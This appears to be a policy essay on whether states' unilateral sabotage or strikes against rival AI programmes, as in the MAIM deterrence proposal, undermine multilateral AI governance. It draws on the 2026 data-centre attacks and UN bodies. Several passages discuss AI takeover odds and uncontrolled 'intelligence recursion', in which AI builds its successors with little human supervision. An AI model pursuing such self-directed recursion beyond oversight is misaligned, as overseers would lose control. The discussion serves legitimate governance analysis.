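# Does unilateral preventive action against AI programmes undermine multilateral AI governance?

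## What counts as unilateral preventive action against AI development

Unilateral preventive action against AI development is an attempt by one state, or a few allies, to slow, damage or stop another country's work on advanced artificial intelligence because they expect that work to become dangerous. Governments have acted this way against nuclear programmes, bombing or sabotaging foreign sites before any weapon existed. Some strategists now want a version of this for AI. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

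Governments have meanwhile begun to write rules for AI together. A state that attacks a rival's AI programme on its own judgement goes around whatever bodies they have set up for the purpose, and the worry is that it also damages them. That worry rests on five premises:

1. States share some norms and institutions for governing AI.
2. Unilateral preventive action breaches those norms or openly disputes them.
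3. Other states doubt the reason that the acting state gives.
4. A breach weakens a norm when others doubt the reason for it.
5. The resulting loss is larger than the cost of leaving the programme alone.

Premises 1 to 4 are enough to conclude that such action undermines multilateral AI governance. Premise 5 supports the further conclusion that a state ought to refrain from it. Someone could accept the first four premises and still favour a strike, if they thought stopping a catastrophe justified weakening institutions.

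A strike on a data centre most obviously violates the general ban on force between states, which is not specific to AI, so a defender of premise 2 has to show how this also damages cooperation on AI. Premise 3 describes only one way a strike could do harm. If other governments believed the stated reason for the strike, they might also conclude that they may attack programmes they fear.

Some informed estimates of the danger of inaction are very high. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the view of Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, that the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thinks the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. But the remedies he discusses include shared safety standards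 and international coordination, and a preventive attack might make both harder to get. A greater danger therefore makes inaction worse, but it also makes the cooperation that an attack could spoil more valuable.

### The terms

A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for states, whether or not it is law. Legitimacy is the belief among other states and publics that an actor or rule has a right to be heeded. A rule can be formally binding but lack legitimacy if few governments think it deserves obedience.

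Action is preventive when it answers a danger that may arise later, and pre-emptive when it answers an attack that the acting state believes to be imminent. The distinction sits awkwardly with AI. A rival may be a week from finishing a new model, which is imminent enough, but finishing a model is not an attack, and the harm that people fear from it may come a year later or never. Most of what a state might do about a rival's AI is for this reason preventive, however short the clock. (Whether the law of self-defence could stretch to cover it is a separate matter.)

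Action is unilateral when a state or a few allies take it without approval from a body that includes their rivals. The number of participants matters less than whether anyone with an interest in refusing approval had the chance to do so.

A threat claim is a state's public statement that another state's AI programme is dangerous enough to justify action against it. The claim may concern what the rival would do with the AI, or what the AI might do if its builders lost control of it. In the second case the builders are in danger too, so they have their own reason to listen if they believe the claim.

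### Why a state can find and disrupt an AI programme

An AI programme is an organised effort by a state or company to build advanced AI, including its staff, chips, data centres and training runs. A training run is the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well on its training data. The most advanced runs need huge clusters of specialised chips, with electricity and cooling to match. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes the data centres that house these clusters as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. Project Rainier, a site in Indiana that serves the AI company Anthropic, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber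 operations*.

A rival can usually find an AI programme's buildings and, in principle, interfere with them or with the supply of chips. This would mostly delay the programme. Eliminating it is harder, because researchers keep what they know and the owner can copy a finished model's files to another site.

A state can intervene in four ways, listed from least to most severe. Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or software abroad. Covert disruption is sabotage in which the state hides its role. In an open cyberattack, the state damages a rival's systems remotely and acknowledges doing so. A physical strike uses armed force against a rival's AI facilities and risks killing people in or near them.

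This order follows openness and physical force, which may not match the harm to the programme. Years without new chips may set a developer back more than a fire in one building. The distinction between covert and open action also matters for the argument, because a state that hides its role makes no claim about a threat. Others then have no stated reason to believe or doubt, so Premise 3 does not apply, at least until somebody exposes the operation.

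### The data-centre attacks of 2026

States attacked data centres several times in 2026, and some of those buildings held AI supercomputers. These attacks are a good test of the definition.

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel opened a war on Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres, and counts all three sites as targets. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* is less certain about Bahrain, where a drone seems to have come down near the site. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s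 Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that AWS concluded in September that it could not restore data held only at two of the sites, though most customers had recovered from backups elsewhere.

Iranian state television claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Just Security's analysts find this explanation odd because an attacker has to establish a target's role before striking it. They also found no public evidence that any of the belligerents' forces had used these buildings.

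Even taken at face value, the reason concerns the buildings' use by an enemy in a war already under way, not the danger of AI. The same reason could be given for striking a fuel depot. Under the law of armed conflict, a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Neither condition depends on how dangerous the AI might one day become. On Just Security's reading, the site must be in military use now, or its owners must plan such use; it is not enough that the site was once used to train a model that an army later deployed.

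Ukraine's strikes in October come closer to preventive action against AI development. Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centres since mid-September. Its Defence Ministry said that two of the Kyiv operators it struck provided internet service to Ukraine's armed forces, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Пошуки альтернативної "перемоги"* (2026) reports that Ukrainian state bodies found no sign of damage to military communications. Between 8 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of Yandex, the Russian search and technology company, at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026) places two of Yandex's three AI supercomputers at Sasovo and the third at Vladimir. On 14 October, drones struck an unfinished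 data centre of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main rival in AI. The centre is due to host Russia's biggest supercomputer from 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia’s biggest data centre* (2026).

The effects on ordinary computing were large. The damaged facilities accounted for about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, and full repair could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex permanently lost about 3% of the affected cloud customers' data.

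The effect on Yandex's AI work is much less clear. The attacks interrupted outside access to YandexGPT, the company's language model, but Yandex has declined to say whether its supercomputers were damaged. The Ukrainian arms maker Fire Point claimed that all three supercomputers became unavailable, according to UNN's *After "Yandex" — "Sberbank"*. Fire Point made drones used in the campaign, so its claim warrants some caution. If the machines did burn, the loss will last, because they run on American-designed Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Sanctions, the mildest kind of intervention, would then have prolonged the damage from drone strikes, the most severe kind.

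Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, explained the strikes as retaliation, telling reporters, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion" (bdnews24, *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia*, 2026). Kyiv also argued that the sites earn revenue for Russia's war and that repairing them ties up Russian resources, according to a BBC report cited by Vesti.bg (*Украински дронове парализираха „руския Google“*, 2026).

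Some reporters saw a third aim. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes the series as appearing to target Moscow's hopes of developing its own AI. Of the 2026 attacks, these come closest to the definition, and the strike on the Sberbank site, where a supercomputer was not yet in service, fits best. Ukrainian planners probably cared about the supercomputers, but wanting to deprive a wartime enemy of a useful technology is different from thinking the technology itself a threat. The choice of targets also suggests that AI was not the main criterion. Ukraine had earlier struck dozens of warehouses of the online retailers Wildberries and Ozon. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) reports that the October attacks also affected sites associated with the Federal Tax Service.

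Russia was also an unlikely source of the danger that preventive action is supposed to avert, though it is hard to establish how far behind it is. Cyprus Mail puts Yandex and Sberbank up to nine months behind the American and Chinese leaders, whereas Martin, at the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that the lag is as much as three to five years. Yandex and Sberbank are well-known companies with public products, so a claim that a secret programme poses a threat would have to rest on estimates at least as uncertain.

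The attacks may still affect AI programmes by changing what people expect. Doug Madory, an internet analyst interviewed in Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (2026), thinks 2026 will prove to be the first year in which destroying data centres by drone became commonplace. Iran has since threatened Stargate UAE, a very large AI campus under development in the Emirates, and Iran's security chief warned in October that data centres would be targets if fighting resumed. Russian companies are looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, and Vladimir Putin has ordered private operators to set aside 10% of their capacity for possible state use. Ukraine is moving digital infrastructure underground.

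The attacks on data centres probably set a precedent for striking AI programmes in one respect, since the next attack will shock fewer people. But every attacker so far has given a wartime reason, either military use or retaliation, so the expectation that data centres won't be attacked in peacetime is largely unchanged. Even if that expectation holds, operators may respond by burying, scattering or hiding their computing, which would make it harder to verify any future agreement that depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are. It is not yet clear how far this has happened at AI training sites, as opposed to ordinary cloud services.

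Public reporting up to 1 December 2026 shows no state attacking an AI programme on the stated ground that the AI was dangerous. This is fairly good evidence that no open attack of this kind has happened, since an attacker that wanted to justify itself would have to give its reasons publicly, but it is weak evidence about covert attacks. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* relays an account from researchers at the consultancy Gladstone AI of an attempted attack on a leading American company's AI data centre, which would have shut it for months had it succeeded. The public does not know who was behind it or why. People may also suspect an attack without evidence of one. After a week of outages at airlines, banks and Microsoft in November 2026, US officials testified that they had found no evidence that cyberattacks were the cause, according to ASPI's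 *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026). With no open case to study, most of the evidence on how governments would react to an attack on an AI programme comes from analogies, especially with attacks on nuclear programmes. Export controls on chips are the exception, because states already use them against AI programmes.

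## Proposals to deter or sabotage AI programmes

No state is known to have attacked an AI programme because it feared the AI, so the case for doing so exists mainly in proposals. An early one came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the danger of losing control of advanced AI. In a 2023 article for TIME, he called for an international agreement to halt the development of the most advanced AI. If a country outside the agreement went ahead, he wrote, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) takes this article as its starting point.

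Yudkowsky wanted states to agree on a rule first and then use force to uphold it. By contrast, *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, predicts that rivals will threaten each other's AI programmes before any agreement exists, and argues that these threats will help to bring agreements about. If this is right, the prospect of preventive action could strengthen multilateral AI governance rather than undermine it.

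### How MAIM is meant to work

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. That September, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the argument in reply to critics.

The case for deterring or sabotaging AI programmes starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it could design new weapons much faster than its rivals, and might even find a way to neutralise their nuclear arsenals. Promises of good behaviour would do little to reassure those rivals. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Rivals would therefore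 prefer to disrupt the project, and at present they could. They could target exposed data centres or exploit lax security at most AI companies, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and build their own successors. A recursion could turn a short lead into a long one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked about doing a decade of research in a year, and at that speed a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of research at the ordinary pace. Humans would also supervise very little of the process, so the state running it might lose control of the result, and even its allies would then have reason to want it stopped.

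The possible responses form an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage to physical strikes and finally to threats against assets unrelated to AI. The lower rungs give the rival a chance to back down. As MIRI points out, they also let the attacker find out whether mild methods work before trying harsher ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe these measures as pre-emption against imminent threats. Most would instead be preventive, since recursive self-improvement by an AI system is not an attack.

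*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates MAIM into a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that threats or acts of sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence on its own. The recommendation is that the United States and China should increase their AI capabilities slowly and together, under a continuing threat of sabotage, because this is probably the safest route. The prediction could come true even if the recommendation is a bad one, since two states might sabotage each other for years without agreeing on anything.

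### From threats to inspections

Hendrycks and Khoja give two reasons why a threat to sabotage a rival's data centre would lead to cooperation. First, wary rivals won't accept a voluntary halt unless somebody can detect cheating and stop it, and sabotage is a way to stop it. Second, states are unlikely to build verification systems without a strong motive, and the risk of sabotage provides one. A government whose data centre is doing nothing alarming might prefer to let inspectors in rather than risk a nervous rival attacking it by mistake.

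According to the original paper, the threat gives states "the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals, such as inspection". States would rely first on espionage, and could later supplement it with checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

MIRI tested the proposal in April 2025 against seven conditions, drawn from the general literature on deterrence:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
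2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. It is credibly able to carry out the threat.
5. It is credibly willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival responds sufficiently to costs and benefits.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. If the United States threatens to disable a Chinese project when it begins a recursion, in which AI automates AI research, American officials have to know when that happens. But a company may already be using AI to write software autonomously, which is acceptable, and the step from there to automated AI research may be short and hard to see from abroad. Inspectors inside the building might be able to detect it. However, China has little reason to admit inspectors until it faces a threat that the United States can enforce, and the United States cannot enforce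 the threat without the information that inspectors would provide.

MIRI raises further problems with the red line itself. A developer can approach it in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training run. A foreign intelligence service has to make the same judgements with much less information.

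Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise line announced in advance. The United States has hinted that it might respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. States could begin with vague lines and ordinary spying, then make the lines more precise through talks. Most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act. If it were faster, better transparency could let states set an earlier line.

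A state with mediocre intelligence might still secure a first, limited inspection by making a threat, and that inspection could make its next threat more accurate. But it has to make its first threats when it knows least about the rival's programme. That is when it is most likely to threaten or attack a harmless project, and when other governments have the best reason to doubt its account. One mistaken strike could end the talks that were meant to make later strikes unnecessary. The power grid is also an easier case than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, because everyone can see when a cyberattack has taken it down.

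MIRI considers two ways out. A state could threaten targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, and so demand inspections without first proving that a recursion had begun. MIRI calls this a kind of blackmail and doubts that it has a precedent. The alternative, which MIRI prefers, is to draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or at the gathering of large numbers of them in data centres. Chip factories and big data centres are far easier to watch than a research method. (MIRI has since drafted a treaty for halting advanced AI development.)

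However, the earlier and easier to monitor a line is, the more ordinary activity it prohibits. A rule against recursion would affect a handful of laboratories, while a rule against large clusters of chips would also restrict companies that want to run existing models for paying customers. MIRI accepts that the latter would delay some of the benefits of AI. States could perhaps negotiate such a rule, but it seems less plausible that one state would enforce it alone against a rival that had never agreed to it, since the rival could correctly say that it was only doing what everyone else did.

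### Whether the threat would work

A red line does not deter if crossing it is worth the risk, even when the line is perfectly visible. MIRI argues that sabotage would delay an AI programme but probably not stop it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Malware that destroys hardware would have to reach different types of chips run by different operators, and someone could switch off the power before it spread to all of them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI also cites tabletop exercises simulating a US-China contest over AI, in which both sides commonly sabotaged each other but still advanced, though more slowly. MIRI concedes that this is a small sample.

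Critics at the research organisation RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, add that a state loses about as much by stopping voluntarily as by being attacked, since it loses the programme either way, so it has little reason not to carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

Suppose a state must decide whether to stop an AI project that a rival threatens to sabotage. Let *q* be the probability that sabotage ends the project, *V* the value of succeeding, and *k* the extra loss from trying and failing, compared with stopping voluntarily. A state that weighs only these things does better to stop if *q* × *k* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *V*. If sabotage works nine times in ten, *k* has to be more than a ninth of *V*. When success would bring permanent security against every rival, the loss of a data centre is unlikely to be that large. The threatening state can raise *k* by also threatening other targets,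 such as military bases, but that is close to threatening war. MIRI likewise argues that threats against the AI project alone look too weak, and that threats strong enough to work carry a much higher risk of escalation.

The calculation leaves out both caution and fear. Governments often avoid gambles that look good on average, and MIRI accepts that a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter a cautious leadership. But a government that expects its rival to win if it stops will see stopping as very harmful too.

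Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, because threats would push a determined rival towards less risky methods and make it spend money on protection that could have gone to research. Their goal for MAIM is only to delay a destabilising project for some years while states move to a verifiable regime. Delay may be enough for that, but the value of sabotage depends on what governments do with the time. A government whose laboratories have just suffered an attack may be unwilling to negotiate with the attacker.

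In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states would carry out threats to sabotage AI programmes. They compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in reply. A nuclear launch is unmistakable and usually traceable, and the victim can expect its own weapons to survive and work. None of this holds reliably for AI sabotage. The attacker also risks retaliation. In 2018 the US government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might decide that American superintelligence was a smaller risk than attacking an American laboratory.

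They question the stakes too. They note that between 2022 and 2025 China stayed only about six months behind the United States and could probably have stolen American models. If the gap stays that small, no state is about to dominate the others, and a state has much less reason to risk war. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would break this pattern. That is possible, but leaders would need to be confident of it before ordering an attack.

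Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of the nuclear comparison beside the point. They argue that MAIM works by disrupting a project, so it does not require retaliation or depend on whether the victim can identify the attacker. This reply works well for disruption but not for bargaining. Nobody can trade an inspection for the end of an anonymous threat, so a state that wants inspections has to identify itself at least to its rival, which exposes it to retaliation. The more cooperative version of MAIM is therefore more vulnerable to Wildeford and Delaney's objection than the purely disruptive one.

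A formal model gives some support to the pessimists. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first treats the United States and China as players in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. In this version, mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth, yet the two states end up sabotaging each other. When players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other's defections, and cooperation may become the better choice. Later versions of the model include repetition, as well as pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that follow from breakthroughs in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja's hopes of cooperation depend on repetition, but their own premise weakens it, because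 a state that expects to win once and for all has little reason to fear punishment in the next round.

Academics are similarly divided. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in deterrence, but Rendall and his co-authors, writing in October 2026, doubt that states would go to war over a rival's AI.

The record so far slightly favours the doubters. In 2025 MIRI asked why states were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI programmes, apart from using export controls, if the logic of MAIM is so strong. States still do not appear to be doing so out of fear that the AI is dangerous. Perhaps governments do not believe in the danger, or think it is some way off. The absence of open threats is therefore only modest evidence against the prediction, but it will be stronger evidence if it continues as AI becomes more capable.

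### What the CNAS report recommends

The idea reached a wider public in August 2026, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China. He does not forecast whether or when AGI will arrive.

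Stokes disputes MAIM's starting point. He argues that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, which might not always work. He also doubts that AGI is the central goal of China's AI community the way it is in Silicon Valley. Both points weaken the case for an attack, because a country that gets AGI first may gain less than its rivals fear, and China may not be trying as hard to get there as American strategists suppose.

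The report ends with nine recommendations for American policymakers, and bombing is not among them. One is to run an exercise testing "when and how the United States might intervene" to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to create diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, and to put AGI on the agenda. Stokes also wants the government to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

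Press coverage gave a different impression. The headline of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributes that advice to Stokes, but the passages TechRadar quotes are more careful. They discuss sabotaging "the leading state's AGI systems" by infiltration or cyberattack, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and describe missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option. They read more like a survey of options for a state that had fallen behind than a recommendation to use them. TechRadar also reports that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, which he expressly avoids doing.

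Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, which relies on the South China Morning Post, reports that Stokes told an online event that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should examine scenarios for disrupting Chinese AGI efforts. He also wanted Washington to start working out what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures. His recommendation that the government prepare for the decision goes well beyond speculation but falls well short of calling for an attack.

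The exercise could conflict with the diplomatic channel. CNAS says policymakers have to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination and cannot resolve it. This is reasonable for private planning, since governments routinely plan for wars they are trying to avoid. But a published recommendation also reaches foreign readers, and Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers*, from a Chinese state newspaper, called the idea a dangerous delusion. The timing was also awkward, because American and Chinese leaders had discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. An exercise could still help the diplomacy if it showed American officials how little they would know when they had to decide, since this would give them a stronger reason to want inspections.

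### Restraint and resilience

Other proposals aim to remove the motive for an attack or the benefit of carrying one out. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the leading state should reassure its rivals. A rival attacks because it fears what the leader will do with its AI, so a leader that could show its good intentions would be safer without threatening anyone.

The obvious objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja make about Russia, is that states don't believe assurances of this kind. To be believed, the leader would have to do something it would not do if it were planning to dominate, such as opening its largest data centres to foreign inspectors. These may well be the same inspections that MAIM is meant to obtain by threats, but here the inspected state volunteers. Nobody needs to detect a violation before the inspectors come in, so the circularity that MIRI found does not arise.

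If the leader volunteers for inspection, inspectors might learn commercial and military secrets, or find out which buildings would be most worth attacking. Reassurance about the leader's intentions also does nothing for a rival that mainly fears the leader will lose control of its AI. To reassure that rival, the leader would have to show that it was developing the technology carefully, or slow down.

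In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, writing for RAND, think that expectations of an overwhelming prize for whoever reaches AGI first are driving a dangerous race. They propose to deter conflict over AI, without disrupting American technological progress, by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, because an attacker gains little from hitting something that will soon recover. Wildeford and Delaney describe a related but harsher strategy, in which the United States protects its AI programme, conceals its progress and commits in advance to massive retaliation. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

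Frelinger and Mueller recommend resilience as a stabilising measure, but this conflicts directly with MAIM, which requires AI programmes to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore ask states not to harden their programmes in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state did so anyway and also refused transparency and talks, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as ample confirmation of belligerent intentions. A state following MAIM could therefore see a rival's resilience measures as preparation for a bid for dominance.

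The attacks on data centres in 2026 weaken that inference, because they gave every government an ordinary wartime reason to bury or disperse its computing. A rival that sees a data centre being fortified can no longer conclude much about what the owner intends to do with its AI. Under MAIM, states could instead put more weight on the refusal of inspections, which would be a better sign of intent, although a country at risk of war also has good reasons to keep foreigners away from its infrastructure.

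### What the proposals assume about norms

Few of these proposals address how an attack would affect international norms. MIRI cites the diplomatic consequences of overt strikes as a reason to doubt that a state would carry out its threats, but doesn't ask whether the strikes would damage rules that other states rely on. None of CNAS's nine recommendations covers this question either, although an exercise on when to intervene would be well suited to it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes MAIM as a hyperactive form of mutual assured destruction, with a relentless danger of pre-emptive action, but this objection is more about stability than norms.

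Wildeford and Delaney describe current norms as an obstacle to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Governments now regard training an AI model as legitimate and firing missiles at a data centre as "beyond the pale". MAIM can work only if they come to see a large training run as akin to an act of war and sabotage as a defensible response.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this change has not happened but expect that it will. They argue that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They expect governments to become warier of anyone building superintelligence, and more accepting of efforts to disrupt it, once security experts understand the technology. A state that disrupted such a project would then, in their view, have little difficulty justifying itself. Rehman and his colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral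 and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is self-defence against an aggressive bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja would not regret it if a strike eroded the present norm, because they think the strike would help replace an outdated norm with a better one. This is a serious reply, but it depends on whether governments' views change before the strike. If most governments already fear superintelligence, a strike may look like enforcement of a shared standard. If a state strikes before then, other governments will judge it by the present norm, under which it has attacked a legitimate business. The analogy with 1930 is also loose, because mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack and MAIM would act before one. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which is the more useful precedent.

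Their norm would also need someone to apply it. Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague red lines by observing that the law constrains people even though it relies on vague words such as "reasonable". But a court that is not a party to the dispute decides what was reasonable, whereas under MAIM the state that feels threatened decides for itself whether the line has been crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend multilateral discussions to clarify the lines, which would narrow the room for disagreement. The state that wants to strike would still decide each case, and any other state could claim the same right, including one that was simply losing the race.

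## The multilateral AI rules and bodies at stake

A state that feared a rival's AI programme, but did not want to judge the case alone, would have few forums in which to raise it. Since 2023, governments have adopted several texts on AI and set up two UN bodies to study and discuss the technology. Premise 1 holds only if these texts and bodies are substantial enough for an attack to damage them.

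Some of the norms in these texts are substantive and concern what states may build or use, as the ban on chemical weapons does outside AI. Others are procedural and concern how states deal with each other, for instance by consulting, sharing evidence or deciding together. A state that struck a data centre could break a procedural norm by deciding alone, even if no substantive norm covered the programme.

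Only one of the main AI instruments is a treaty, and it was not yet in force in late October 2026.

| Instrument | Who takes part | Binding? | What it asks of states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolutions of 2024 | All UN members | No | Promote safe AI, widen access to it, stop some harmful uses | Led one, supported the other | Led the other |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | No | Nothing directly; it reports on evidence | Voted against | Voted for |
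| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | No | Discuss and compare approaches | Objects to it | Supports it |
| Summit declarations since 2023 | Varies by summit | No | Study risks together, cooperate on safety | Signed at Bletchley, not Paris | Signed at both |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one ratification | Once in force | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Signed, not ratified | Not a signatory |
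| Declarations on military AI | Roughly 35 to 60 states each | No | Use military AI lawfully and under human responsibility | Endorsed those of 2023 and 2024, not 2026 | Endorsed one in 2023 |

### The UN resolutions

The General Assembly gives each of the UN's 193 members a vote, but its resolutions on a subject like AI are only recommendations. In March 2024 it adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, without a vote. The United States introduced the resolution, and according to the UN's record, the American representative spoke of the many existential challenges AI poses.

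Most of the resolution encourages states to do things they might do anyway, such as testing AI systems before deployment. One paragraph goes further. In AGORA's copy of *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), the Assembly calls on all states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. This norm is substantive but loose, since it covers the use of AI but not its development, and each government decides for itself which risks are undue.

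The Assembly also encouraged investment in safeguards for AI, including physical security. This sits awkwardly with MAIM, which depends on AI programmes staying vulnerable.

China led a second resolution in July 2024, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which is mainly about helping developing countries build and use AI. It had more than 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. In its preamble, members agreed that all states should enjoy equal opportunities to design and develop AI. They also noted with concern that actions inconsistent with international law and the UN Charter could hinder AI development and global cooperation.

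Of everything the Assembly has adopted on AI, that last passage comes closest to a warning against preventive attacks, and the United States supported the resolution that contains it. But the passage is in the preamble, which creates no duties, and it refers only to actions that are already unlawful on other grounds. Its drafters may have been thinking more of economic restrictions than of military attacks. ABC News reports that the Chinese ambassador thanked the United States for its help but strongly criticised a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI.

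### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, again without a vote. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives one of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, based on existing research. The Panel can therefore describe the dangers of a type of AI, but it has no power to inspect a particular programme or recommend that anyone stop it.

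The Panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days where governments and others discuss cooperation and compare their approaches. The co-chairs of the first Dialogue only had to summarise it, but those of the second, due in New York in May 2027, must consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. The Assembly may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, in a review during its 2027–28 session.

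The United States has turned against the Panel and the Dialogue. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, the American representative insisted on a recorded vote. She called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian nominee had conflicts of interest, including a role in managing a state-owned bank.

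China is much more supportive. In September 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that no country could solve the problem alone and that the UN should play the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Donald Trump had said the day before that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. China's support seems sincere, but it has required little of China so far, since neither body can restrict a Chinese AI programme.

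Nearly 170 states attended the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis of their statements, finds little common ground on principles. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law, but the Group of 77 and China (a large bloc of developing countries), Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. The statements also contained very little about a forum that could keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. Access to the technology was the only recurring theme that looked likely to produce commitments.

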